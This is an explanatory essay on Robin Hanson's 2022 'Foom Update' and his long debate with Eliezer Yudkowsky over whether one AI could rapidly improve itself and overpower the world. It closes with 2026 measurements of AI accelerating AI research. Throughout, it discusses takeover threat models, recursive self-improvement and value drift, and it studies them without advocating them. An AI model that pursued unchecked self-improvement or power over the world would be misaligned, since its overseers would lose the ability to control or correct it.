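# Robin Hanson's 2022 "Foom Update": his case against a sudden AI takeover after deep learning

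## What did Hanson and Yudkowsky disagree about in 2008?

"Foom Update" is a short blog post that the economist Robin Hanson published in May 2022. In it he asked whether the success of large neural networks should change his mind about "foom", a scenario in which one AI system improves itself so fast, in days to weeks, that it overpowers the rest of the world. Hanson had argued since 2008 that this was unlikely, mainly against Eliezer Yudkowsky, who thought it likely.

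Hanson teaches economics at George Mason University. His university biography, *Robin D. Hanson*, also lists master's degrees in physics and philosophy and nine years as a research programmer at Lockheed and NASA. Yudkowsky is an AI theorist at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, best known at the time for his work on "Friendly AI", AI whose goals would stay good for people. In 2008 the two shared a blog, Overcoming Bias, where they argued from June to December, with guest posts by Carl Shulman and James Miller.

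Hanson and Yudkowsky debated live at the trading firm Jane Street in June 2011. According to *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011*, the motion was that the first movers in an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger share of their new world than the first movers in farming and industry had. Yudkowsky argued for it and Hanson against. Hanson counted the debate as a win but gave the result little weight, since contrarians usually win such debates. Yudkowsky's institute later collected the posts, a transcript of the live debate and some later papers in Hanson and Yudkowsky's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013).

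### What Yudkowsky meant by foom

Yudkowsky wrote on 1 December 2008 that he expected "a fast, local increase in capability" at some point in the development of AI. "Fast" meant weeks or hours rather than years or decades. The AI would become far smarter than anything else around, and it could quickly deliver technology that humans would need decades to develop, probably including full molecular nanotechnology.

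That statement claims that the growth is fast, that it happens inside one project while everybody else stays roughly where they were, and that it comes from the AI's work on its own design. One can accept some of these claims and reject others. Yudkowsky noted that most critics objected to "fast", but Hanson objected to "local".

Yudkowsky thought his argument would work as well if the foom took two years instead of a week. An ordinary processor performs about 10^15 consecutive operations in a week and about 10^19 in a century, so he considered the whole range narrow. Hanson replied that if the AI was visible after one year, the world would have a year to destroy it. Yudkowsky answered that keeping a project secure for two years is difficult but "hardly unheard-of".

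In November 2008 Hanson estimated a less than 1% chance that a single hand-coded AI would go suddenly and without warning from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. He guessed that Yudkowsky put the chance above 10%. By Hanson's account, they agreed that machine intelligence would more likely than not appear within a century, that its impact would be almost unprecedented, and that some people should already be working out how to make it friendly.

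### Yudkowsky's case

Yudkowsky credited the idea to the statistician I. J. Good, who had described an "intelligence explosion" in which a smart mind makes itself smarter and so gets better at making itself smarter.

Yudkowsky's argument depends on a distinction between architecture, the general design of a learning system, and content, the knowledge and skills the system has accumulated. He held that intelligence comes mostly from architecture, and that architecture comes mostly from deep insights. His standard example of such an insight was the Bayes net, a mathematical way of representing how some facts affect the probability of others. If a handful of these insights makes most of the difference between a weak AI and a strong one, a small team that finds them can leap ahead of everyone else.

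Yudkowsky drew his evidence from human evolution. Humans and chimpanzees share about 95% of their DNA, and their brains have much the same gross structure, yet only humans build cities. Natural selection acted on the human line with roughly constant force, and the later steps do not seem to have taken exponentially longer than the earlier ones. Yudkowsky inferred that better mind design does not run into diminishing returns on the way to human intelligence. He saw no reason for diminishing returns to begin at that level, since neurons run at less than a millionth of the speed of transistors and human reasoning has many visible flaws. In *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* (2008), he guessed that modelling other minds led to better self-modelling, which led to language, which led to politics, and so on, though he admitted that the fossil record could not confirm the order.

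Yudkowsky argued that an AI could improve its own ability to design. For most of history, he said, the designer stayed the same while its products improved. Natural selection bred better animals, but apart from rare events such as the invention of sex, the animals did not improve natural selection. People invented science with the same brains that had invented farming. But if a capable AI wrote a better algorithm for storing and retrieving memories, it could replace the one it runs on and take on the next problem with a better mind.

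Yudkowsky illustrated the effect of self-improvement with a wheelbarrow. If a labourer pushes it at a constant speed (dx/dt = c), the distance covered grows linearly. If the speed is instead proportional to the distance already covered (dx/dt = kx), the distance grows exponentially (x = x₀e^(kt)). Human progress was already accelerating before any AI could improve itself. Yudkowsky thought that once an AI began to do so, its capability would either stay flat, because it was too weak to improve itself much, or go foom.

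The threshold in that claim came from nuclear physics. In December 1942 Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago stacked layers of uranium and graphite into a pile. Each splitting atom releases neutrons, and k is the average number of those neutrons that split another atom. With the 57th layer in place and the control rod far enough out, k reached 1.0006 and the radiation doubled every two minutes, whereas at 0.9994 it would have died away. A tiny change in a feedback process can therefore greatly change the outcome. Yudkowsky conceded that the analogy is inexact, because an AI cannot repeatedly apply the same improvement to the same line of code and must invent a new one each time. This is a large concession, since Hanson's doubts were largely about how hard the next improvement would be to find.

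### Hanson's case

Hanson opened the main series of posts with an imaginary company called UberTool. Firms that make tools also use them, and sometimes one kind of tool helps improve another, which then helps improve the first. UberTool has found a set of tools like this. It plans to spend millions on repeated rounds of mutual improvement, keep the main gains to itself, and emerge only when its costs are so low that it can enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance of success. He wrote that bursts of mutual improvement do happen but usually run out quickly, and he counted no more than three in human history that had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

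Douglas Engelbart's team was the closest thing to a real UberTool that Hanson knew of. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help people build better tools. In 1968 his group showed an audience of computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. It lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Its inventions spread widely, but they had not made the team itself radically productive, even at improving its tools. Hanson thought this was because a tool needs thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users.

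Yudkowsky found it "flabbergasting" that anyone would compare Engelbart's mouse to a self-improving AI, because people who invent better tools still think with the brains they started with. He had a point, and Engelbart's story is better evidence about what a closed team can do than about what happens when a mind redesigns itself. But this doesn't answer Hanson's question of why the AI's team would need fewer small insights from outside than Engelbart's did.

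Hanson calls the issue here lumpiness, the degree to which progress comes in a few large innovations rather than many small ones. If AI progress is very lumpy, one lucky team can end up far ahead. In a 2019 interview, AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he gave his reasons for doubting that it is. Research on innovation finds mostly small advances, with an occasional larger one. The best locomotive available has improved fairly smoothly since about 1800. In academic work, the few most cited papers account for a relatively small fraction of all citations, and the pattern is the same in every field. Big ideas also tend to need many small matching ones before they work, which smooths progress further. But citations only loosely measure what a discovery lets people do, and smooth progress in locomotives is weak evidence about a technology that might take over its own development.

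Hanson next argued that a leader's advantage is smaller when its knowledge leaks to others. He thought humans left chimpanzees far behind because chimpanzees could not copy what humans had worked out, while the first farmers and industrialists held much smaller leads because their neighbours could copy them. Firms that share standards copy each other even more easily, and firms that buy from each other pass some of the winner's gains on to its suppliers. Shulman objected that companies and armies do keep secrets, sometimes for years. Hanson had claimed only that human projects leak far more to each other than humans ever leaked to chimpanzees, and had not denied that some secrets are kept.

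Hanson thought content mattered more than architecture, the opposite of Yudkowsky's view. He admired Cyc, Douglas Lenat's long-running project to give a computer common sense by writing down vast numbers of facts by hand. If Lenat was right that knowing a lot matters most, a small team with a brilliant new architecture would not get very far. In a later post, Hanson compared minds to cities. Cities work well by getting lots of details right, so nobody expects a genius to discover a deep theory of cities and build one that makes all others obsolete. Yudkowsky thought Cyc had no real knowledge at all, and wrote that he would not fear it with a million programmers and a computer the size of a moon. Cyc was an awkward example for Hanson to pick, but his argument does not depend on it, since a system can be rich in content without anyone typing the content in.

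Hanson answered the argument from apes in his 2016 book *The Age of Em*. The passage, which Muehlhauser reproduced in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (2016), lists fifteen objections to a local intelligence explosion in one sentence. Hanson wrote that human and primate brains seem to differ only modestly, and that humans seem to have won mainly by sharing culture. Culture plausibly has its own threshold, past which a species passes on skills well enough that they accumulate without much change to the brain. He added that in sixty years of AI research, high-level architecture had mattered only modestly for performance. These objections are thinly supported. A reader complained that the works Hanson cited made a weaker case than his flat assertions, and Muehlhauser "definitely" agreed, though he had introduced Hanson as one of the best-informed critics of the scenario.

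### Where the argument stuck

By December 2008, Hanson was asking what the core argument for foom was. He estimated that for an AI to go from unimportant to stronger than the rest of the world, its capability would have to grow by more than twenty orders of magnitude, or some sixty doublings, in about a week. Yudkowsky rejected that figure. He imagined some years of work to reach a critical point, followed by two to six orders of magnitude of growth up to nanotechnology, and then further growth. They were partly measuring different things, since by capability Hanson meant total capacity to get things done, something like economic output.

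Hanson also distrusted the mathematics of the self-improvement loop. A model with only two factors that speed each other up can produce infinite growth, whereas real economies have dozens of factors that affect each other and usually grow exponentially. The dispute can be expressed as dx/dt = kx^(1+a), where x is capability, though neither man wrote it this way. If a = 0, growth is exponential. If a is even slightly above zero, x becomes infinite at the finite time 1/(akx₀^a), where x₀ is the starting capability. If a is below zero, each doubling takes longer than the last. Diminishing returns lower a and self-improvement raises it, but nobody in 2008 had measured either effect for AI.

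Their evidence was history, and they read it differently. Hanson took Yudkowsky's theory to predict that the great speed-ups of the past came from changes in how designing gets done, such as writing and science. He thought this was wrong for farming, since few early farmers could write and what they wrote did not help them farm. Yudkowsky replied in their joint volume that Hanson was reading too much into his theory, which supported only loose, qualitative conclusions. Hanson fairly asked why, in that case, anyone should worry that a future change of this kind will cause a speed-up, and Yudkowsky's answer left his theory hard to test. But Yudkowsky also had a good objection. Every trend Hanson relied on came from a world in which human brains, all running at the same speed, did the inventing, so why should the trends hold once something else does it? Hanson himself gave a chance of between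 a quarter and a half that his historical series would not continue roughly as before.

Hanson and Yudkowsky never settled whether human flaws show that some progress beyond the human level would be easy. Yudkowsky thought that correcting the obvious flaws would speed up the thinking part of science at least a thousandfold. Hanson said that people can spot flaws in things they don't know how to build, as when he could tell that a car's bumper was too heavy without knowing how to make a car.

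### Emulations first, and AI much later

Hanson thought brain emulations would probably arrive before AI whose intelligence was written directly. An emulation, which he later called an "em", is a computer model of a particular human brain that behaves as that person would. Most veteran AI researchers thought that success by writing intelligence directly was many decades off, and Hanson accepted their estimate. Reasonable projections of existing trends suggested that emulation would take two to six decades. He called his disagreement with Yudkowsky on this point modest.

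In a post titled "Emulations Go Foom", Hanson described how brain emulations, or ems, would arrive. He wrote that dozens of groups would try to build one once a project with a 1% chance of success cost less than a billion dollars. The winner would struggle to stay much more than a year ahead. Its engineers would cut the cost of running an em by several orders of magnitude, easily at first and then with increasing difficulty. Its owners might make trillions, and its home country might dominate the world as much as Britain once did. Fast ems would then work on better ems and computer chips, and the whole economy would speed up.

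This is recursive self-improvement, AI making better AI, by almost any reading. Hanson never denied that it would come or that growth would be very fast, but he did deny that one small project would capture the gains. Scott Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a popular retelling, presents Hanson as thinking the AI revolution would be gradual, like the agricultural and industrial ones. The comparison is right that there would be many inventors, but "gradual" can mislead, because Hanson thought the next transition might take a few years at most and leave the economy doubling every week to month.

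Shulman thought that even ems could produce a single winner. A government could scan a few loyal experts, copy them by the million, test the copies for loyalty and restore them from backups whenever they drifted. Its workforce would then be more unified in purpose than any company or army has ever been. Hanson doubted that the copies would stay loyal, pointing out that twins fight and ideologues split into factions. His answer seems weak against a government that can check and reset its workers at will. Shulman's objection also bears on Hanson's central claim, because a government could concentrate power this way without a brilliant new architecture.

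Apart from ems, Hanson thought human-level AI was very distant. In 2019 he told AI Impacts that it was probably at least a century away and perhaps several. This estimate also depended largely on how lumpy he expected progress to be. If AI could arrive in one lump at any moment, an average wait of two hundred years would still imply a one in two hundred chance of it arriving next year, which he agreed was high enough to act on. But if AI requires a long series of small advances, and the field is at most halfway there, the chance of finishing in the next five years is far lower. He relied on experienced researchers' judgement that the field was not close, and thought the boom of the 2010s was much like earlier ones.

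Hanson could be badly wrong about the date and still right about the concentration of power, but both questions affected what he thought people should do. He accepted that if foom were likely, people could influence it only beforehand, and since nobody could say when it would happen, they would have to start early. In 2019 he gave foom more than zero probability but thought many people overestimated it. Without foom, he expected people to notice problems with AI while there was still time to deal with them, and he compared starting decades ahead to asking people in the year 1000 to prepare for nuclear war.

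## What did Hanson claim and concede in 2022?

Hanson published *Foom Update* on 6 May 2022, after many years of not writing about foom. AI researchers had been demonstrating impressive new systems, and some people had urged him to change his views in response.

Hanson began by asking when to think about controlling a new technology. How to control a thing usually depends on its details, so people have mostly waited until they had actual examples. Nobody in the year 1000 could have worked out much about controlling cars or international courts. Yet by 2022 some people were already putting a lot of effort into controlling what Hanson called "advanced artificial general intelligence", or AAGI, meaning AI with abilities higher and broader than those of an individual human brain. He wrote that their most common argument for making this exception was foom.

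In the scenario the post describes, the system that fooms starts out weak and fully under its sponsors' control, but it can act in the world and has general values that drive its actions. It examines and modifies itself until it is more capable than all the humans and other computers of its time combined. These modifications also change its effective goals in large and unpredictable ways. People who worry about this "value drift" want to learn how to prevent it before anyone starts such a process.

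One commenter objected that most people who fear foom worry more about mistakes in an AI's initial values than about those values drifting later. If so, evidence that an AI's goals remain stable would not reassure them much.

### The evidence and the concessions

The recent systems used fairly simple architectures and basic algorithms. Engineers trained them on very large datasets to produce models with enormous numbers of parameters, the adjustable numbers in which a neural network stores what it has learned. Hanson granted that, compared with earlier AI, these models performed impressively on an "impressively wide range of tasks", but he added that they were still quite far from displacing humans in any substantial fraction of what humans do.

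Hanson thought other features of the systems mattered more for foom. Their values had remained "quite simple and very separate" from everything else in them, and they had done "basically zero" self-reflection or self-improvement. He did not explain the remark about values, but it fits the way engineers train a language model. They set a simple measure of success, such as predicting the next word, and the model cannot change it. Researchers have since begun to test the separate question of whether the finished model picks up goals of its own.

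Hanson concluded that recent developments gave little support to the idea that AAGI would come soon through self-improvement, or that self-improvement would cause large value drift. In his view, the way AI was advancing did not look much like the foom scenario.

Near the end of the post, Hanson conceded that the new systems suggested "a substantial influence of architecture on system performance", though not obviously a greater influence than in most earlier AI. He added that the very best systems were not much better than the second and third best, which he took as weak evidence against a future in which one system is vastly better than the rest. He named no systems and gave no measurements, so this claim was hard to check at the time.

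Hanson accepted that foom was possible and that somebody should work on it, but he complained that far too many people treated it as the default future. He did not concede that AAGI was near, that foom had become more likely, or that ems would arrive after AAGI.

A commenter on the post thought Hanson had looked too narrowly for self-improvement, and proposed the term "human-assisted foom". The commenter argued that AI technology was already helping people to improve AI, because modular kits were making it easier to try out basic design ideas and better data was making the results easier to test. Another reader asked whether language models' growing ability to write code counted as progress towards recursive self-improvement. Hanson's "basically zero" is fair for a system that redesigns itself, but less fair if recursive self-improvement includes AI helping to make better AI, for which the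 evidence has grown a great deal since 2022.

### Ems and the distance to AAGI

Hanson wrote that he did not see recent systems "as saying much about whether ems or AAGI will appear first". Scott Alexander had concluded otherwise in April 2022, writing in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* that machine learning had progressed much faster than brain uploading, so ems were looking less likely to come first. Alexander was judging Hanson's older position, since "Foom Update" had not yet been published.

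Others soon agreed with Alexander, also without addressing the post. Jotto999 (2022) criticised Yudkowsky in *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records* for implying that he had a strong forecasting record, and a long argument followed about who had done better in 2008. The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo wrote there that ems coming first looked "pretty unlikely". Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, said that nobody could settle the bet yet but that the likely outcome was already clear.

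Alexander seems to be right about this. If one of two technologies advances quickly while the other barely advances, the faster one becomes more likely to arrive first. Hanson could reject this conclusion only by claiming that the new systems had barely brought AAGI closer, and he did think AAGI was "still a long way off".

Hanson based this view partly on an informal survey in which he asked AI researchers how far their own fields had come towards human ability in twenty years, then extended the trend. Melanie Mitchell, who studies analogy, answered 5%, and at that rate the remaining 95% would take another 380 years. Christiano called the method crazy. He gave OpenAI's model at the time ten random letter puzzles of the kind Mitchell had used in her research, and it got nine right. In the one it missed, "a" becomes "ab" and the solver must say what "z" becomes. The model answered "zb", and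 Christiano presumed that the right answer was "zy". Ten puzzles don't establish human-level analogy, but the result does suggest that an expert's rough percentage shouldn't be extrapolated linearly over centuries.

Alexander also thought the slow progress of brain uploading probably made Hanson's position less relevant than in 2008. This is true of Hanson's forecasts about an em economy, but much less true of his case against foom. That case depends on innovations being mostly small and quick to spread, and it applies equally well to AI that isn't based on brain scans.

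### How much does missing self-improvement prove?

Hanson called his own evidence weak, and gave no probabilities. An invented example shows how weak it might be. Suppose somebody starts with a 5% belief that foom will happen (F), and then sees that the AI of 2022 does not improve itself (E). Suppose also that this sight was certain if foom is not coming. Bayes' theorem gives the new belief:

P(F|E) = P(E|F) × P(F) / [P(E|F) × P(F) + P(E|not F) × P(not F)]

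If there was a 95% chance of seeing no self-improvement this early even with foom coming, the probability of foom falls only from 5% to 0.0475 / 0.9975, or 4.8%. If that chance was 50%, the probability falls by nearly half, to 0.025 / 0.975, or 2.6%.

The higher figure fits Yudkowsky's 2008 theory better. He expected self-improvement to do little until an AI crossed a threshold, so someone who accepted his theory would expect to see no sign of foom in systems well below it. But there is also some support for a lower figure. According to 1a3orn's *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* (2023), a pseudonymous writer's review of the debate's predictions, Yudkowsky's institute was openly seeking money in 2006 to build a recursively self-improving AI. Anyone who expected foom to start from a program designed to rewrite itself should have been a little surprised when the field advanced by training ever larger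 networks instead.

Hanson called the evidence weak because he thought AAGI was so far off that it might look quite different from the systems of 2022. Someone who thinks AAGI is close should therefore expect it to resemble current systems more, and give the evidence more weight than he did. But that person will probably also expect AI to become good at AI research soon, in which case it is not very reassuring that weaker systems had not yet improved themselves.

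The calculation also leaves out any evidence for foom. Suppose that a simple architecture is twice as likely to produce broad ability in a world headed for foom as in any other. Seeing that happen would, by itself, raise a 5% belief in foom to 9.5%. Combined with the 50% figure above, it would cancel Hanson's evidence and leave the belief at 5%. These numbers are also invented, but they show why so much depends on how he interpreted the evidence from architecture.

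### Did Hanson concede enough on architecture?

Yudkowsky had been saying since 2017 that events favoured his view on this question. His example was AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's program for the board game Go. Earlier versions of AlphaGo used one neural network to suggest moves and another to judge positions, and they learned partly from the games of human experts. AlphaGo Zero had a single network, no hand-designed features and no human games to learn from. It became superhuman after three days of playing against itself and was the strongest version so far.

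Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, noted that AlphaGo Zero discarded all the knowledge of Go that players had built up over centuries and played better. Hanson had expected AI to need many components from many companies, but one laboratory built AlphaGo Zero with a simple design. Yudkowsky also pointed out that in about two years, Go programs had gone from never coming close to beating a professional to being far better than any human. No program had redesigned itself along the way, so he thought that something resembling foom did not even require self-improvement.

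This last point weakens "Foom Update". Hanson tested a scenario in which a system transforms itself, but Yudkowsky had already allowed for very fast gains without self-transformation. If a foom could come from people improving and simplifying an architecture, then seeing no self-improvement in 2022 is hardly any evidence against it.

Yudkowsky admitted that AlphaGo Zero was not a general AI and that Go is a closed system, where a program can learn everything by playing itself. Hanson built on this in his reply, writing that the issue was how fast one system could grow relative to the rest of the world, across a range of tasks about as broad as the world economy. Computer science already had many simple, general tools that beat humans at particular jobs, such as methods for sorting lists and linear regression for making predictions, and AlphaGo Zero added one more. But people solve most problems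 with complicated combinations of simple tools, where the details matter more than the architecture. Hanson therefore saw the discovery of one more tool as little evidence that a final one would ever let its inventors overtake everyone else.

This is a persuasive answer about Go, but Hanson also said that better evidence would come from measuring how complex strong, broad systems are. He suggested that until artificial systems rivaled the brain, people could study the strongest and broadest ones available, even if those were far below human level. A reader who found Hanson more convincing than Yudkowsky proposed a similar test, and said that a long record of AI becoming more capable without becoming more complex would support Yudkowsky's view.

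The large models of 2022 were the kind of system Hanson had in mind, since by his own description they had simple architectures and did an impressively wide range of things. Kokotajlo had made the same connection earlier, in the comments on Yudkowsky's post. He wrote that GPT-2 and GPT-3, two language models from OpenAI, used an off-the-shelf architecture and a lot of computing power to beat many kinds of specialised algorithms, and that GPT-3 did substantially better than GPT-2 just because it was bigger. He was less sure that OpenAI had pulled far ahead of everyone else. A year later he judged that GPT-3 had been a year or two ahead and that others had only just surpassed it.

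According to AI Impacts, Hanson said in 2019 that his view of intelligence could change if he saw big, lumpy innovations that greatly improved a system's performance, or evidence of important architectural differences between human and other primate brains. In 2022 he responded only that the influence of architecture was "not obviously" out of line with earlier AI, and he made no comparison to support this.

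He also did not address some of his own earlier predictions. In the May 2022 thread, Zack M. Davis recalled that Hanson had expected programs able to use Cyc, a hand-built store of common-sense facts, well before programs able to use ordinary human writing. Language models had clearly proved this wrong. Hanson had also called it "pure fantasy" to think that feeding raw data into the right mathematical architecture could produce human-level intelligence. The models of 2022 had not disproved his claim, but they had made the idea he dismissed seem much less far-fetched.

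So Hanson conceded too little on architecture. He could have defended himself better by arguing that a large language model is simple in design but very rich in content, most of which comes from human writing. He had always said that a mind needs to know a great deal, but he wrongly thought that people would have to put the knowledge in piece by piece. On the comparison with apes, one reader, Peter McCluskey, had moved towards Hanson's view. Commenting on the AlphaGo Zero post, McCluskey cited Joseph Henrich's book *The Secret of Our Success*, which reports that three-year-old children do slightly worse than three-year-old chimpanzees on most parts of tests resembling IQ tests, and better only at social learning. He asked why, if humans owed their success to a much better general architecture, it is so hard to see at that age.

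### Scoring the 2008 predictions

In 2023, 1a3orn searched the collected debate for predictions that could be checked against what happened in the following fifteen years. The table words each claim so that Yudkowsky agreed with it and Hanson disagreed.

| Claim | 1a3orn's verdict |
|---|---|
| Cyc is not a promising approach | Yudkowsky was right |
| AI will come before ems | Yudkowsky looks right, but both men were very unsure |
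| AIs will not easily exchange what they have learned | Hanson was right |
| One project's improvements will not help others much | Hanson was right |
| Algorithms matter much more than computing power | Hanson was right |
| AI can largely do without human knowledge | Too unclear to call |
| Simple architectures will generalise widely | Too unclear to call |

1a3orn asked whose followers the events would have surprised more, and concluded that Hanson had probably done a little better, though a reader who gave Cyc a lot of weight could call it a tie. Davis had warned a year earlier that such comparisons are subjective, because people can explain afterwards why they were less surprised almost as easily as they rationalised their view in the first place.

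Hanson did best on computing power. Yudkowsky had guessed that a mind about as smart as a human could run on a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps from 1996. Hanson had written that AI succeeds when hardware gets cheap enough to "implement old methods more vigorously". The boom in neural networks began in 2012 with AlexNet, an image-recognition program that used mostly old methods on graphics chips, which let its makers train a much larger network than before. From then until 2020, the computing power used in training runs doubled about every six months. A comment on the review put the total increase at more than ten thousandfold, compared with a 44-fold gain in the efficiency of algorithms. Another commenter thought the 44-fold estimate was too high.

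One critic replied that researchers given modern chips in 2008 might still have needed many years to invent today's language models. They could have got quite far on 2008 hardware, the critic argued, if they had instead been given the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the architecture behind those models. This is a reasonable argument that ideas were scarce too, but it doesn't support the guess about desktop computers, because training even a small model in the critic's scenario would still take a supercomputer or specially made chips.

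Commenters argued more successfully against 1a3orn's verdicts on sharing. 1a3orn had called Hanson "the clear winner" because most of the field had settled on one architecture and engineers often reused parts of one network in another. They could also average the parameters of two image generators adapted from the same original and get a working mixture. Several commenters would have given this point to Yudkowsky. Averaging works only if the networks share a starting point and their early training, and companies mostly trained each new language model from scratch. Others replied that researchers had joined an image model to a language model with only a linear mapping between them.

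Yudkowsky had been talking about AIs that trade knowledge with each other, and 1a3orn admitted that no AI was yet enough of an agent to do that, so "clear winner" was too strong. But whether rivals can catch up matters more for foom, and they don't need to copy anyone's parameters to do so. By 2023 hobbyists were training small open models on text from GPT-4, which gave those models some of its skills without access to its internals.

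A similar dispute concerned whether improvements to one AI would help others. 1a3orn pointed out that a better transformer would help with speech, images and text, in any company. A commenter thought Yudkowsky had meant a single AI learning to reason better by changing its own parameters. Those changes are useless to a different network. Both are right about the kind of improvement they describe, and foom as Hanson defined it in 2022 is closer to the commenter's kind.

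On human knowledge, 1a3orn thought AlphaGo Zero was some evidence for Yudkowsky, but noted that DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II had needed human games to get started, and that GPT-4 had learned from a significant fraction of everything people have written. One commenter would have awarded Hanson this point without qualification. On simple architectures, Yudkowsky has said he told Hanson in the debate that humans design cars without a "Car Design Cortex", but 1a3orn searched the whole book and could not find the remark.

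The commenter who sided with Hanson on human knowledge also credited Yudkowsky on short timelines and very general architectures, and Hanson on the importance of computing power, huge investment and large projects that sell their output to the world. Dividing the credit by subject seems fairer than giving a total score. Hanson's points are more relevant to whether one project can get far ahead of all the others, which is the part of foom he had always doubted most.

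## Are AI systems improving themselves, and do their values stay put?

In *Foom Update*, Hanson relied on two observations about the AI systems of 2022: they did "basically zero" self-improvement, and their values were separate from everything else in them. Readers at Overcoming Bias doubted the first because models were learning to write code and helping people build AI, and both trends have gone much further since. But nearly all the evidence so far is about laboratories that work faster because their staff use AI, while the foom scenario involves a single system that rewrites itself and far outpaces its makers.

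### Does self-improvement have to come first?

In 2022 Nate Soares, who then ran Yudkowsky's institute, defended its long interest in recursive self-improvement. In *Why all the fuss about recursive self-improvement?*, Soares and Bensinger described it as a conservative argument for a larger conclusion, that a sufficiently smart AI would quickly leave humans far behind. Because of deep learning, Soares had come to think that people might "fumble their way" to an AI that can do drastic things before it does much self-improvement. If the first such mind is a complicated mess, it might work out how to build deadly nanotechnology before it works out how to improve itself. He still saw a decent chance that self-improvement would matter early on.

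If Soares is right, Hanson's first observation offers almost no reassurance, because a world heading for disaster would also contain systems that don't improve themselves. But without the self-improvement loop, Soares needs another reason to expect one system to gain so much so fast. He pointed to a threshold like the one between chimpanzees and humans, and admitted that he or Yudkowsky had probably conflated the two thresholds in the past.

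Paul Christiano replied under the post that making AI better is one of the many jobs people do, so AI should become superhuman at it at about the same time as the others. He guessed that AI would first overtake people at 15% to 60% of tasks. AI would take over some parts of research while people still did others, and progress would speed up over years. He also rejected Yudkowsky's idea of a critical point, borrowed from nuclear physics. He wrote that even a weak system can make improvements that lead to more than one further improvement, so what matters is how long each round takes.

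Christiano's view supports most of Hanson's case. He expected companies to share AI's improvements to AI much as they share ordinary research. He also predicted that by the time AI doubled the pace of AI research, similar systems would be producing at least hundreds of billions of dollars a year in other fields. But his account suggests that "basically zero" is the wrong measure, because he expected self-improvement to start as mediocre help with programming, which AI systems were already providing in 2022.

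Soares answered that it mattered which dramatic change came first, and that the order so far did not fit his understanding of Hanson's theory. He doubted that language models could reach fully automatic programming, and said he would be surprised if coding assistants improved smoothly until they could build something as complex as Twitter.

### AI research in late 2026

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures their progress by time horizon. A model with a one-hour horizon completes half of the tasks that take a skilled human an hour. The figure was about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that public models reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks, and that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate it grows tenfold in a year. This growth is very fast but fairly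 steady, which fits Christiano's expectations better than Soares's.

Most of these tasks involve software and have answers that a computer can check. Models do worse where success is a matter of judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Choosing a research direction takes this kind of judgement, so for now the models need people to tell them what is worth doing.

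The most direct evidence comes from inside Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff spent eleven weeks there between August and October 2026, holding about fifteen interviews and studying internal data. They compared how fast Anthropic's scores on a broad index of capabilities rose before and after October 2025. The later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other choices in the analysis gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4.

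METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Taken literally, this means AI added 0.72 to the old rate of 1, and other changes added 0.18. Without AI's help, Anthropic would then be moving at 1.18, so AI makes it about 1.6 times as fast.

Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the ground that it could help other developers. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) stressed METR's conclusion that there was no sign yet of a bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns, but regretted that the supporting analysis was redacted. He also noted that the well-known forecaster Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. In a companion paper,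 *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed little catastrophic risk, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the "AI 2027" scenario, shortened its forecasts, mainly because of an estimate that AI was already speeding up one laboratory's research. All the forecasters who wrote it now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow down. Previously, even the one who expected it soonest gave it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. They give AI a 35% to 65% chance of beating top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Hanson had called AAGI "still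 a long way off", and these forecasters plainly disagree.

Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, released OpenAI's record of its models' pretraining loss. This is a language model's average error in predicting text it has not seen, before engineers train it to be an assistant. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted a line with one bend to the figures for OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast.

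Self-improvement might produce a bend like that, but there is a more mundane explanation. The pseudonymous commentator gw (2026) pointed out in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up this kind of training for two years. Then, at about the time of the bend, it finished a model that its president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. If so, ordinary human work and a stock of unused computing power could have produced most of the drop.

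Broader measures of capability don't show the same bend. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's hypothesis that models differ in how well they use longer outputs, which would weaken the link between prediction and performance. Although the loss record is good evidence that progress at OpenAI sped up, it is poor evidence that AI was the cause.

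### A faster laboratory and a self-rewriting system

None of these measurements recorded a model redesigning itself. People still lead Anthropic's research, though one forecast that Mowshowitz quotes extrapolates from the company's internal data and predicts that Claude will lead the research in mid-2027.

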